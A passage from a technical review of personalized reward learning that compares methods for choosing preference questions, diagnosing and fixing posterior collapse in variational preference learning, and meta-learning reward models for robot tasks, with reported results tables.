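Zhou and Biyik do this without an encoder or data from earlier users. They keep a distribution over the weights of one person's reward network, but let the weights vary in only a few directions. They find those directions from an initial round of training, then update the distribution after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking an uncertain quantity. On simulated control tasks, their method needed no more comparisons than four other methods of measuring a network's uncertainty, and it ran much faster. But it does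 not use what earlier users have in common, and the main reason to train an encoder is to use that information.

Choosing questions well matters even more when preferences vary by degrees. Suppose a user wants the half-cheetah to run at some speed between 0 and 3 metres per second, and always prefers the clip closer to that target. Each answer shows whether the target is above or below the midpoint of the two speeds. If the robot always picks speeds whose midpoint is the middle of the remaining range, five answers narrow the range to about 0.1 metres per second. If it picks midpoints at random from the full range, the expected width is about 0.9 metres per second. Wrong answers make this search risky, which is why ANOLE uses Berlekamp's volume. Information gain accounts for wrong answers through the answer probabilities, but only if the model's estimate of how often people make mistakes is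 about right.

### VPL's fixed set of questions

VPL chooses all its questions in advance and gives every new user the same set. Poddar and colleagues find the set as follows:

1. Draw many random sets of pairs from the available data, with between two and eight pairs in each.
2. For each set, run the encoder on every possible combination of answers. Two pairs have 4 combinations and eight pairs have 256.
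3. Calculate the information gain, which is the uncertainty about z before the answers minus the average uncertainty after them.
4. Keep the set with the highest gain.

The search uses random sets because there are too many to check. Even 100 candidate pairs would give 186 billion sets of eight. The designer runs the search only once, after training, so a new user never has to wait for it.

In simulated control tasks, VPL produced better policies with chosen questions than with the same number of random ones. Poddar and colleagues report in their main text that VPL reached the same performance with half the questions, but in an appendix that about two chosen questions did as well as about eight random ones. Either figure is plausible. If a quarter of the pairs conflict, eight random pairs contain two conflicting ones on average, so skipping the other six would be enough to explain the larger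 reduction.

The calculation assumes that the posterior is Gaussian and that every combination of answers is equally likely. The second assumption can distort the estimated information gain. For example, a real user asked the fast-or-slow question twice would give the same answer both times 79% of the time, but the assumption makes this 50% likely. The estimated gain from asking twice would then be 0.44 bits, less than the 0.47 bits from asking once, even though a second answer can never reduce the expected information. The search may therefore undervalue questions that confirm an earlier answer.

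The search also relies on the encoder's uncertainty estimates. If the encoder outputs a narrow posterior even when the answers to a question reveal nothing, the search will choose that question.

A fixed set of questions also prevents the robot from following up on what it learns. In the target-speed example, five fixed questions can at best divide the range into six parts of 0.5 metres per second each. Choosing each question based on the previous answers narrows the range to about 0.1 metres per second. This matters much less with only two types of user, since everyone needs the same kind of question.

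### Questions that suit the task and the person

Information gain depends on what the robot believed before asking. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied a simulated robot arm that starts with ten demonstrations and then asks for comparisons. Someone showing the arm how to carry a cup of coffee might keep the cup away from a laptop but forget about its distance from people. The demonstrations would then mislead the robot about how much that distance matters, and it would waste its first questions correcting the mistake.

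Their method detects which features the demonstrations neglected and discards what the robot had inferred about them. The information-gain formula then automatically favours questions about those features. In simulation, this improved the learned behaviour by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information gain. The method had no encoder because the reward was a weighted sum of known features, but the lesson also applies to latent-variable methods, whose prior comes from earlier users. If a new user is unlike them, the robot may ask about the wrong things.

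Merker and colleagues also tested the method on 12 people, who answered ten comparisons per task. The robot learned a better reward when it used the improved prior, and also when it told people which feature it was unsure about. These explanations made the questions easier to answer, but they can make people focus too narrowly. In simulations with only one neglected feature, the explanations helped at first, but performance then declined because the answers no longer showed how to balance that feature against the others. One participant was likewise unsure how much weight to give the feature.

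The participants followed goals the researchers set, so the study did not test personal preferences. They watched simulated clips because running arbitrary trajectories on a real arm is unsafe. This is a general problem for robots that choose their own questions, since the most informative pair may include behaviour the robot should never perform near a person.

The robot also needs to know only the preferences that matter for its current task. *VISTA* (2026), which personalizes language models from survey answers, scores a question by how much it should help predict the answers the system needs. A robot about to carry a cup could use the same idea to skip questions about how the user likes clothes folded, even if it is very uncertain about the answers.

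*VISTA* also lets the number of questions vary. It stops when the best remaining question scores below a set fraction of the best score at the start. If that fraction were one-tenth, the robot in the cup example would stop after two answers for the fast carry, because the best remaining gain of 0.04 is less than a tenth of the initial 0.47. It would keep asking after one answer each way.

Questions that are informative for the robot can frustrate the person answering them. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that information gain favours options that the robot currently rates as equally good, because the answer breaks the tie. Even as its estimate improves, the robot keeps showing these evenly rated options instead of the behaviour the person wants, so the person sees no progress and may conclude that the robot isn't learning. The paper proposes choosing questions that also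 let the person see the robot's behaviour improve.

### Learned query policies

A robot that chooses questions by information gain normally plans only one question ahead, and it has to search through candidate pairs before each question. A learned query policy is a network that takes in the answers so far and outputs the next question directly. Training it on many simulated users does most of the computation in advance, just as training an encoder does for inference.

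*PABBO* trains such a policy with reinforcement learning. Its transformer scores many candidate pairs, using the previous answers and the number of questions left. During training, its reward is the value of the best option shown so far. Future rewards count too, so it can learn to ask a question that helps only later. Because these rewards are a weak training signal, the network also learns to predict which of two options a simulated user would prefer.

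The policy was about 12 times faster than the fastest method based on Gaussian processes. After training only on synthetic functions, it ranked second in accuracy on a dataset of preferences about sweets and third on one about sushi, so it transferred reasonably well to human preferences.

Because the policy looks for the best option, it is unlikely to show two poor behaviours, even if the choice between them would reveal a lot about the user. This may make its questions more pleasant to answer, but less useful for training a reward model that must score many other behaviours later. The policy also needs a separate model for each number of input dimensions and a lot of training data, and it does not model how people make mistakes.

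*ALINE* (Huang, Wen and Bharti, 2025) comes closer to what a latent-variable method needs. It trains one transformer both to infer unknown quantities and to choose the next question, using the transformer's own estimate of the information gained as the reward. The designer can also specify which quantities matter. The method performed well on standard problems in experimental design and on a model of how people respond to stimuli, but these are much simpler than comparisons of robot behaviour. Because the reward depends on the network's own estimate, an overconfident network could be rewarded for questions that provide little information.

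A robot may not need a learned policy to choose its questions. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared a questioning policy trained by reinforcement learning with a Bayesian method, using language-model assistants and simulated users. The Bayesian method first learns from complete user profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then treats each new user as a latent variable, updates its estimate with Bayes' rule and chooses questions by information gain. Its responses matched users' preferences 80.8% of the time, compared with 68.5% for the learned policy, and it needed 2.5 to more than 15 times fewer interactions.

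The simpler method also adapted more to the user, though it had only about 12,000 parameters and the learned policy had 8 billion. When two users gave different answers to the same question, the simpler method changed its next question 39–62% of the time, compared with 0–28% for the learned policy. Bose and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning struggles because it has to discover how preferences are related while also learning how to ask about them, with feedback only at the end of each conversation. That criticism applies less to *PABBO* and *ALINE*, which also learn directly from prediction tasks or from their own information gain.

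Most of the improvement came from learning how preferences are related across users. Choosing each question adaptively cut only about one further question from each conversation. For a robot, this suggests good training data and a good encoder should come before a sophisticated way of choosing questions. But the users in this study answered direct questions about their preferences, and the method learned from complete profiles, which robot designers rarely have.

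An average saving can also hide large differences between users. *Adaptive Elicitation of Latent Information Using Natural Language* (2025) compared chosen questions with random ones on student tests, opinion surveys and a guessing game. Choosing questions helped most in predicting answers that fewer than 30% of the population gave. The percentage improvement on these answers was five times as large as on all questions for the opinion surveys, and more than ten times as large for the student tests and the guessing game. Random questions are often enough to recognise a typical user, so users with unusual preferences gain most from well-chosen ones.

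## When does the reward model ignore the inferred user?

Choosing questions well doesn't help if the reward model makes no use of the answers. In posterior collapse, the encoder's output doesn't depend on the user, so the shared reward model becomes one reward function for everyone. Researchers already knew of this failure in variational autoencoders. In *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gihoon Kim and Euntai Kim found posterior collapse in VPL for 8 of the 12 combinations of dataset, language model and KL weight in their main test.

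### How collapse happens

Early in training the encoder has learned nothing, so z is close to noise. The reward model also receives the two options, which are often enough to predict the answer, since nearly everyone prefers a smooth carry to a jerky one. The reward model therefore first learns to score the options by themselves and gives z little weight. Changes to the encoder's output then no longer improve the predictions, so only the KL term still trains the encoder. That term is zero when the encoder outputs the prior for every user, so training pushes the encoder toward the prior. At that point z is noise, and using it would make the predictions worse.

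Kim and Kim saw the reward model ignore the inferred user in VPL. The encoder's means and log-variances carried some information at first, then drifted to zero, their value under the prior. Kim and Kim suggest this happens because the reward network can predict many answers from the text alone, and because noisy answers about complicated texts are hard to compress into one vector.

The Bradley-Terry formula also makes z easy to ignore, because anything that z adds equally to both rewards cancels out. To affect a prediction, z has to change how much some feature of the options, such as speed, matters. The encoder must learn to put the user's taste for speed into z while the reward model learns to combine that taste with each option's speed, and neither step helps much without the other.

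Collapse can happen without a heavy KL penalty. In the cup example, a weight below about 0.47 made personalization worthwhile, and Kim and Kim's weights were far lower, from 0.0000003 to 0.00003. Suppose all 1,024 dimensions of z had a mean of 1 or −1 and a variance of 1. The KL term would be 512, so even at the largest of these weights the penalty would be 0.015, far below the gain of 0.33 from knowing a cup user's type. Such a small penalty probably matters only once the reward model has stopped using z.

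### Why overall accuracy can hide it

A collapsed model, which ignores the inferred user, can still score well. In the pets dataset from Poddar and colleagues, simulated users compare descriptions of four animals. They all like birds best and rabbits least, and disagree only about whether they prefer cats or dogs. A single reward model predicted 94.9% of the answers correctly, so a collapsed VPL model could do the same. On the cat-and-dog pairs alone, the single reward model scored 63.3% and VPL scored 100%.

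When two types of user are equally common, a single reward model gets half of the conflicting pairs right, so personalization can raise overall accuracy by at most half the conflict rate. If 6% of pairs conflict, the largest possible gain is 3 percentage points. A gain that small is easy to overlook, so designers should measure accuracy on conflicting pairs separately.

### Tests for collapse

One check uses only the encoder. It measures how much the posterior mean of each dimension of z varies across many different context sets. A dimension counts as an active unit if this variance exceeds a small threshold, which Kim and Kim set at 0.005. For example, a dimension with means of 0.9, −1.1, 1.0 and −0.8 is active because their variance is about 0.9, while one with means of 0.01, −0.02, 0 and 0.01 is inactive because their variance is about 0.0002. If no units are active, the encoder gives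 practically the same mean for every user.

This measure counts any kind of variation. Context sets contain different questions, so a dimension that tracked only the subject of the questions would count as active even if it held no information about the user's preferences. The measure also doesn't show whether the reward model uses z.

Replacing z with random noise from the prior tests whether the reward model uses z. If it does, its predictions should get worse. In the cup example, replacing the correct type with a random one lowers the average log-probability of an answer from −0.37 to −1.13. In Kim and Kim's collapsed VPL runs, noise made almost no difference. The test can mislead when the KL weight is very low. The encoder's outputs may then lie far from the prior, so predictions could get worse only because the reward model never trained on values like the noise.

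Giving one user another user's z avoids this problem because both values come from the encoder. *VISTA* includes this test on two surveys of real people and one set of simulated users. Each question offers a choice between statements or responses, and the table shows the share of held-out answers that *VISTA*'s model predicted correctly.

| Data | Person's own z | No information about the person | Another person's z |
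| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World Values Survey, US and UK | 78.9% | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| The same survey, divisive questions only | 71.1% | 58.7% | 55.1% |
| PrimeX, opinions predicted from general beliefs | 63.2% | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| Food2D, simulated tastes in food | 62.5% | 49.7% | 51.1% |

On the World Values Survey, the model did 8.7 points better with a person's own z than with someone else's, so it clearly used z. But it did worse with someone else's z than with no personal information, so the actual benefit of personalization was 6.2 points. The benefit was twice as large on divisive questions. On PrimeX, the benefit was under 2 points, although the respondents' answers carried some information about them.

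### Swap-guided preference learning

Kim and Kim's remedy came from another test, in which they swapped the preferred and rejected options in every pair of a user's context set. This creates an imaginary user with the opposite tastes. In a VPL model that worked, the encoder's mean for the imaginary user was roughly the negative of the real user's mean, and the variances were about the same. In a collapsed model, the swap changed neither the mean nor the variance.

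The cup calculation shows why a working encoder behaves like this. Two answers favouring the fast carry give log-odds of 4 for "speed user", and reversing both answers gives −4. The estimate moves to the opposite side of the prior, but the amount of evidence is the same, so the uncertainty doesn't change.

Swap-guided preference learning (SPL) trains the encoder to produce this pattern. It runs the encoder on both the real and the reversed answers and adds a guidance loss to VPL's objective:

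½ (1 + cos(μ, μ′)) + η × ½ (1 − cos(ℓ, ℓ′))

Here μ and ℓ are the mean and log-variance for the real user, and μ′ and ℓ′ are those for the imaginary one. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The first part falls from 1 to 0 as the means go from identical to opposite, and the second part is 0 when the log-variances point the same way. Kim and Kim set η to 0.1, so the means have more weight than the log-variances.

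The cosine depends on the vectors' direction and hardly at all on their length. Means of 0.01 and −0.01 give about the same guidance loss as means of 1 and −1, so an encoder can have a low loss while putting almost no information into z.

SPL also changes the shape of the posterior. VPL's Gaussian has a single peak, whereas SPL passes each sample from the Gaussian through two steps of a normalizing flow, which can bend the distribution into other shapes. Each step multiplies the sample by a scale and adds a shift. In an ordinary flow of this type, both depend on a context vector c, an extra output of the encoder. SPL splits c into two parts, using the vector c′ from the imaginary user:

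c_d = (c − c′) / 2 and c_s = (c + c′) / 2

If c is (3, 1) and c′ is (−1, 1), then c_d is (2, 0) and c_s is (1, 1). Reversing the answers turns c_d into (−2, 0) and leaves c_s unchanged. SPL uses only c_d for the shift and only c_s for the scale. The real and imaginary users answer the same questions, so anything in c that depends only on what the questions are about cancels out of c_d.

Kim and Kim prove that the split reduces an upper bound on how far the predictions for the two users can be from exact opposites. Their proof compares worst-case bounds, so it doesn't guarantee a smaller error in practice.

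The last change is adaptive conditioning. VPL simply appends z to the vector e that represents an option. SPL uses z to compute a scale γ and a shift δ for every number in that vector:

e′ = γ(z) × e + δ(z)

If one feature measured speed, z could multiply it by 1 for a user who prefers speed and by −1 for one who prefers care. The reward model can then use z to directly change how much each feature matters, as the Bradley-Terry formula requires.

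Kim and Kim tested every combination of the three changes on UltraFeedback data with the same four types of simulated user as in Poddar and colleagues' harder test. These results are for the language model Llama-3.1-8B:

| Changes to VPL | Accuracy | Active units |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guidance loss | 57.2% | 0% |
| Adaptive conditioning | 57.0% | 0% |
| Guidance loss and adaptive conditioning | 56.9% | 0% |
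| Flow | 59.1% | 11% |
| Flow and guidance loss | 62.1% | 94% |
| Flow and adaptive conditioning | 62.1% | 93% |
| All three | 62.2% | 96% |

The flow was essential, and adding either the guidance loss or adaptive conditioning to it brought nearly the full benefit. Splitting the flow also helped, since the complete method's accuracy fell to 60.6% with an ordinary flow. The guidance loss mattered more with the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, where removing it lowered accuracy from 61.6% to 58.5%. Adaptive conditioning helped most when some preference labels were wrong. When Kim and Kim flipped 25% of the labels, SPL scored 61.4% with the smaller model, compared with 58.1% without the conditioning.

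### Results at different KL weights

On the four-type data, VPL had no active units at any of the three KL weights, with either language model. Its accuracy stayed between 56.9% and 57.3%, about the same as a single reward model. SPL scored between 61.5% and 62.5%, with 77% to 96% of its units active.

The results on two types of user are harder to interpret:

| Language model | KL weight | VPL accuracy | VPL active units | SPL accuracy | SPL active units |
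| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0000003 | 62.0% | 0% | 62.6% | 73% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000003 | 62.4% | 88% | 63.3% | 93% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00003 | 62.3% | 14% | 62.7% | 70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0000003 | 62.5% | 0% | 63.6% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000003 | 62.7% | 91% | 63.7% | 97% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.00003 | 62.5% | 91% | 63.4% | 90% |

Lowering the KL weight did not keep VPL's units active. None were active at the lowest weight, and about 90% were active at a weight ten times higher. More importantly, the active units barely improved VPL's score. With about 90% of its units active, VPL scored within 0.1 points of a single reward model, which scored 62.3% with the smaller language model and 62.6% with the larger one.

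A latent can therefore be active without being useful. VPL's encoder may have recorded the subject of the questions, or the reward model may have ignored good information about the user. The data also left little room for improvement, though SPL still beat the single reward model by about 1 point. Giving each user someone else's z would help explain the result, but Kim and Kim did not report that test.

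The same thing happened when the models received only two to four comparisons per user on the four-type data. VPL had 31% active units and scored 56.9%, the same as a single reward model. SPL had 61% active units but scored only 58.1%, compared with 61.6% in the standard setting of up to eight comparisons. SPL therefore beat a single reward model by only about 1 point when comparisons were scarcest, which is the situation that matters most for a robot with a new user.

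### Why did VPL do so much better in its original tests?

Poddar and colleagues' results look very different, although both teams built their data from UltraFeedback and used the same types of user.

| Test | Language model | KL weight | Single reward model | VPL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two types, Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0 | 49.8% | 74.8% |
| Two types, Poddar and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | 0 | 47.2% | 76.4% |
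| Two types, Kim and Kim | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000003 | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Two types, Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000003 | 62.6% | 62.7% |
| Four types, Poddar and colleagues | GPT-2 | 0 | 53.5% | 61.5% |
| Four types, Kim and Kim | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.000003 | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Four types, Kim and Kim | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.000003 | 57.4% | 57.1% |

The most likely explanation is the choice of pairs. Poddar and colleagues' two-type test kept only pairs on which the types disagreed, about 4,000 of UltraFeedback's 64,000. Kim and Kim describe no such filter. Their two-type and four-type training sets both have 27,818 examples per type, whereas a filter for disagreement would probably have left different numbers. Their single reward model also scored 62% on two types, which would be impossible if two equally common types disagreed on every pair.

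When every pair conflicts, the reward model cannot beat chance without z, so it has no easier pattern to learn first. When most pairs don't conflict, it can make good progress while ignoring z, which makes collapse more likely. The original VPL model lost its advantage when half the answers were flipped, so it did use its context.

The language models may also have contributed, since a stronger one gives the reward network better information about each response, which makes z easier to ignore. On the pets data, Kim and Kim's VPL model scored 99.7% with Llama-3.2-3B but 75.3% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B, while SPL scored 100% with both.

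Poddar and colleagues set the KL weight to zero on UltraFeedback, so their scores there support conditioning a reward model on an encoder's output, but not the use of the KL term. Kim and Kim did not test a weight of zero, so they did not rerun the original method exactly. But the weight probably doesn't explain most of the difference, because VPL did no better at the lowest weight they tested than at the others.

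### Other remedies

*VISTA* combines SPL's guidance loss with free bits, which exempt a small amount of information from the KL penalty, so matching the prior exactly does not lower the penalty any further. It also refines z with gradient steps. Even so, 6 of the 15 training runs in its search for good settings collapsed. Four of these had 16 dimensions in z and two had 64, while all three runs with 32 dimensions succeeded. The search is too small to show that 32 is a safe choice in general, so training such a model will probably require checking several runs.

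Collapse is a particular risk when each user's data stays on their own device. Koo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences*, argue that each device then has so few comparisons that the KL term outweighs the prediction error. They replace the standard Gaussian prior with a weighted mixture of other users' posteriors. Each device uses Gumbel-Softmax to learn a nearly discrete choice of which users to resemble, although z itself remains continuous. A further loss pulls each user's z towards one of two well-separated points.

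Half the users in the test had only comparisons about helpfulness, and half had only comparisons about harmlessness. GPT-4o compared the resulting chatbot's responses with those of a fixed baseline. For helpfulness, plain VPL won 56% of the time for users seen in training but only 49% for new users, close to the 47–48% of methods without personalization. The new method's win rate fell only from 65% to 63%.

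The test favoured the method because the two groups had separate sets of comparisons, so the encoder could have recognized a group by the subject of its conversations. There were also as many target points as groups. In the published formula, z only adjusts the scores of the first and second options, by amounts that do not depend on what the responses contain. For a fixed z, this could favour the first option, but not the more helpful one. It is therefore unclear how much the inferred preferences contributed to the results.

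*Probabilistic Digital Twins of Users* (2025) reports that early runs of a similar encoder also collapsed, and that a simpler approach, limiting the encoder's variance and tuning the KL weight, solved the problem. Kalra and colleagues use "posterior collapse" for a different failure, in which the encoder produced invalid numbers during VPL runs on two simulated robot tasks.

### Comparisons from real users

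Ryan and colleagues tested VPL on comparisons from real chatbot users instead of simulated ones. They used their filtered set of 131 users from Chatbot Arena and 723 from PRISM, an international dataset that focuses on values and controversial subjects.

| Method | Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.2-3B | Chatbot Arena, Llama-3.1-8B | PRISM, Llama-3.2-3B | PRISM, Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
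| VPL | 56.7% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 58.2% |
| Single reward model | 69.0% | 68.3% | 61.7% | 64.3% |

VPL's margin of error on Chatbot Arena is nearly 6 points, so its score with the larger model is not clearly better than guessing. Two other personalized reward models scored between 54% and 61% across the four tests, so the problem is not specific to VPL.

The single reward model had much more training data. It could learn from all the comparisons in the original datasets, including 23,025 training examples from Chatbot Arena, because it did not need several answers from the same person. The filtered benchmark has only 23 training users from Chatbot Arena and 280 from PRISM, and 23 people are too few for an encoder to learn much about how users differ. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of the two kinds of model, but a designer with similar data would face the same choice between them.

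We can't tell from these scores whether VPL's encoder collapsed, because Ryan and colleagues did not report active units or test one user's z on another user. It may also be hard for any method to personalize to the real preferences in these datasets. When Ryan and colleagues added written descriptions of each user to the single reward model's input, its accuracy did not clearly improve either.

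## Is it better to encode the comparisons or to fine-tune on them?

Gradient-based adaptation avoids posterior collapse, in which the model learns to ignore the latent variable z, because it doesn't use z. It trains the reward model's weights on the new comparisons, which makes it more flexible than an encoder but more likely to overfit when there are only a few comparisons. A compromise is to keep the network fixed and search for the z that best explains the comparisons.

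### How MAML learns a starting point

MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) looks for starting weights from which a few training steps are enough to fit a new task. It uses two loops:

1. The inner loop takes one training task, copies the starting weights ψ and takes a step that reduces the loss on some of that task's comparisons: ψ′ = ψ − α∇L(ψ).
2. The outer loop measures the loss of the adapted weights ψ′ on other comparisons from the same task, then adjusts the starting weights to reduce it: ψ ← ψ − β∇L(ψ′).

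Here α and β are step sizes, and L is the comparison loss, which is the average of −log P(recorded answer) under the Bradley-Terry formula. Hejna and Sadigh write their objective with the same data in both loops, but they list 32 comparisons for each loop in their settings.

Suppose the reward model for the cup has a single weight w, the reward of the fast carry minus the reward of the slow one. At w = 0, it predicts either answer with probability 0.5. One inner step from there moves w to 0.5α if the user prefers the fast carry and to −0.5α if the user prefers the slow one. A pooled model also ends up at w = 0, which is useless as a reward function but ideal as a starting point because it is equally close to both types of user.

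The step size matters too. A cup user's second answer agrees with the first 79% of the time, so the loss after adaptation is lowest if one step produces a prediction of 79%, which requires α = 2.65. With this step size, MAML makes the same prediction after one answer as Bayes' rule. Hejna and Sadigh learn their inner step sizes during pre-training, using a technique from *How to train your MAML* (2018).

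The outer loop also has to account for how the starting weights affect the inner step, as *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) emphasizes. For a user who prefers the fast carry, starting the cup model at w = 0.1 instead of 0 raises the adapted weight by only 0.034, because the model already leans towards the right answer and the inner step is smaller.

A single fine-tuning step has the same weakness as averaging in NP-BTL. Because the loss is an average, two answers for the fast carry produce the same step as one, and the prediction stays at 79% instead of rising to 87%. More steps would raise the prediction, but it would not stop at 87%. As long as every answer agrees, a larger w always fits better, so the model eventually becomes almost certain even after one answer. The number of steps therefore controls how far a few answers can move the model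 from what it learned in pre-training.

### Few-shot preference learning on robot tasks

Hejna and Sadigh used MAML to pre-train a reward model on ten tasks from Meta-World, the robot-arm benchmark. Each task had 25 variations, such as different object positions, and a simulated oracle labelled 6,000 comparisons for each variation, or 1.5 million in all. The clips came from a few episodes of random behaviour and from expert policies for the same task, its variations and other tasks, with noise added to the experts' actions.

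The robot then learns a new task by alternating between practice and questions:

1. Every 5,000 steps of practice, the system asks for 8 to 20 comparisons. After a random first round, it picks pairs on which three reward networks disagree most.
2. It resets the reward networks to their pre-trained weights and adapts them to all the answers collected so far.
3. It uses the new rewards to relabel the robot's stored experience and continues training the policy.

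The reset is important because MAML optimized only the pre-trained weights for fast adaptation. A version that continued from the previous round's weights generally beat PEBBLE, which uses no earlier tasks, but did worse than the version with resets.

Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on six tasks that were not in the pre-training data. They gave it one-twentieth of the largest budget in the original PEBBLE experiments:

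| New task | Comparisons with pre-training | Comparisons for PEBBLE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Window Close, Door Close | 200 | 4,000 |
| Door Unlock, Button Press | 500 | 10,000 |
| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 50,000 |

The pre-trained method reached a success rate near 100% on almost all tasks, averaged over five runs. On every task except Button Press, it eventually did as well as a policy trained on the true reward. PEBBLE could not learn a useful policy with the smaller budgets. On Window Close, Door Unlock and Sweep Into, the pre-trained method got nearly the same results with half the smaller budget.

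This is strong evidence that earlier tasks can replace many comparisons on a new one. But "few-shot" here means hundreds or thousands of comparisons, whereas ANOLE uses ten and VPL's control experiments use 2 to 16. The reduction also doesn't count the 1.5 million simulated comparisons used in pre-training.

The tests with people used fewer comparisons. One expert user answered 36 comparisons to move a point to a goal, 48 to make a two-jointed arm reach a target, 64 to close a window and 100 to close a door. Sessions lasted from about 22 minutes to an hour, with four policies training at once. PEBBLE failed to close the window but made some progress on the door, probably because the arm could slam into it, while the pre-trained reward encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh give this as an example of pre-training restricting the learned reward too much.

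People also found many of the questions hard to answer, because the clips that the networks disagreed on most were often ones that looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh therefore let users skip questions and chose more of the questions at random. As in ANOLE's human test, the participants followed an assigned goal instead of their own preferences.

In the final test, the researchers ran policies on a real Franka Panda robot arm after training them in simulation, with 200 simulated answers for reaching and 2,000 for pushing a block. The table gives the average distance from the goal at the end.

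| Method | Reach, goal 1 | Reach, goal 2 | Push, goal 1 | Push, goal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With pre-training | 6.1 cm | 5.6 cm | 18.8 cm | 5.6 cm |
| PEBBLE | 10.5 cm | 12.9 cm | 28.0 cm | 17.3 cm |
| Distance that counts as success | 2.5 cm | 2.5 cm | 5 cm | 5 cm |

Pre-training helped at all four goals, but the average distance never met Hejna and Sadigh's standard for success. The distances don't show how much of the remaining error came from the reward model and how much from moving the policy out of simulation. No person answered comparisons for the real arm.

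### Cost per user

Encoding requires very little storage per user. VPL's largest z for control has 32 numbers, which take up 128 bytes at 32-bit precision. Hejna and Sadigh's three reward networks each have three layers of 256 units, for a total of more than 390,000 weights, or about 1.6 megabytes. A million users would therefore require 128 megabytes with VPL and 1.6 terabytes with the fine-tuned networks. A designer could store only each user's comparisons and repeat the fine-tuning when necessary, which would save storage but take more computation.

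The encoder also needs less computation, since it handles a new user in one forward pass. Hejna and Sadigh take up to 40 adaptation steps after each round of questions, and if the reward model still matches fewer than 95% of the answers, they continue with ordinary training. This is quick for a small reward network but would be much slower for a reward model built on a large language model, where every step passes gradients through the whole network.

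### Why can an encoder stop improving?

If the reward model correctly describes the population of training users, no method can predict the answers of a new user from that population better on average than Bayes' rule. Gradient steps can then help only if the encoder approximates Bayes' rule poorly or the new user is unlike those in training.

The amortization gap is the loss from using one encoder for every user. For a given user, it is the best lower bound that any allowed distribution over z could achieve, minus the bound that the encoder's output achieves. In the earlier cup calculation, an encoder that became certain after one answer had a bound 0.13 below that of the exact posterior, so its amortization gap is 0.13. Optimizing the distribution for that user would remove the gap.

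Changing z doesn't help if no z fits the user's preferences. Suppose the training users differed only in how fast they wanted the cup carried, and a new user wants it kept away from a laptop. For every z, the model gives the same reward to two carries at the same speed, even if only one passes over the laptop. It therefore gives each carry a 50% chance of being preferred, however many comparisons the user answers. Fine-tuning the weights can fix this, as long as the network receives the laptop's position as an input.

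*On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) tested whether this difference matters in practice. A method is consistent if it finds the right solution to any task given unlimited data. Researchers usually call gradient-based methods consistent because gradient descent generally works in practice, but it isn't guaranteed to find the right solution in deep reinforcement learning. Fixed encoders are not consistent, because they may misidentify an unfamiliar task however much data they receive.

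The experiments trained agents on one range of tasks and tested them on another. For instance, a half-cheetah trained to run forwards at 1 to 2 metres per second might have to run faster or backwards. A score of 1 means the adapted agent did as well as one trained from scratch on the new task, and 0 means it did no better than an untrained agent. The two encoder methods are RL² and VariBAD, which infers the task with a variational autoencoder, much as VPL infers a user.

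| Method | Navigation | Navigation, sparse rewards | Half-cheetah, new speeds | Half-cheetah, from speed to direction | Half-cheetah to ant, or the reverse |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MAML | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| VariBAD, fixed weights | −0.20 | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| VariBAD, with gradient steps | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| RL², fixed weights | −0.49 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.22 | 0.00 |
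| RL², with gradient steps | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.39 |

The fixed encoders mostly failed on unfamiliar tasks, but gradient steps corrected this. With those steps, VariBAD matched or beat MAML in four of the five settings. A designer can therefore start with an encoder and train the weights later if its predictions stop improving. Xiong and colleagues describe a similar existing method, MIER, which updates only its task-inference module on familiar tasks and also updates the policy on unfamiliar ones.

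The scores make the result look more encouraging than it is for a robot learning from a person. The agents learned from rewards, and the gradient-based versions received far more experience of each new task than the few episodes that the fixed encoders used. Someone who answers ten comparisons cannot supply that much data. A score of 1 means only that the agent eventually caught up with training from scratch. Hejna and Sadigh expect that for a task very different from the pre-training tasks, learning a reward from scratch would work better than adapting.

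MAML scored zero on sparse navigation because the agent explored only in the direction where it had found goals during training, so it never received a reward to learn from. Learning from comparisons could fail in a similar way. If the robot never shows the user a path that avoids the laptop, the answers contain no evidence that the user wants one, whether the robot encodes the comparisons or fine-tunes on them.

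On familiar tasks, an encoder can adapt with much less data than fine-tuning. *Adaptation of Quadruped Robot Locomotion with Meta-Learning* (2021) tested PEARL and MAML on a simulated four-legged robot that had to infer which direction to walk. PEARL succeeded 100% of the time after three episodes, while MAML succeeded 45% of the time after 20 episodes and one inner step. But MAML was adapting a policy, which is harder than adapting a reward model, so this result is weak evidence about how an encoder would compare with Hejna and Sadigh's method.

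### Wrong answers and uncertainty

Hejna and Sadigh had four people train the two-jointed arm with 48 comparisons each. Their method beat PEBBLE for every user, but its performance declined when fewer than 75% of a user's answers agreed with the true reward. VPL also tolerated 25% wrong answers in Poddar and colleagues' language tests. The tasks were different, and four users are too few to locate a threshold precisely, so these results do not show that the methods are equally robust.

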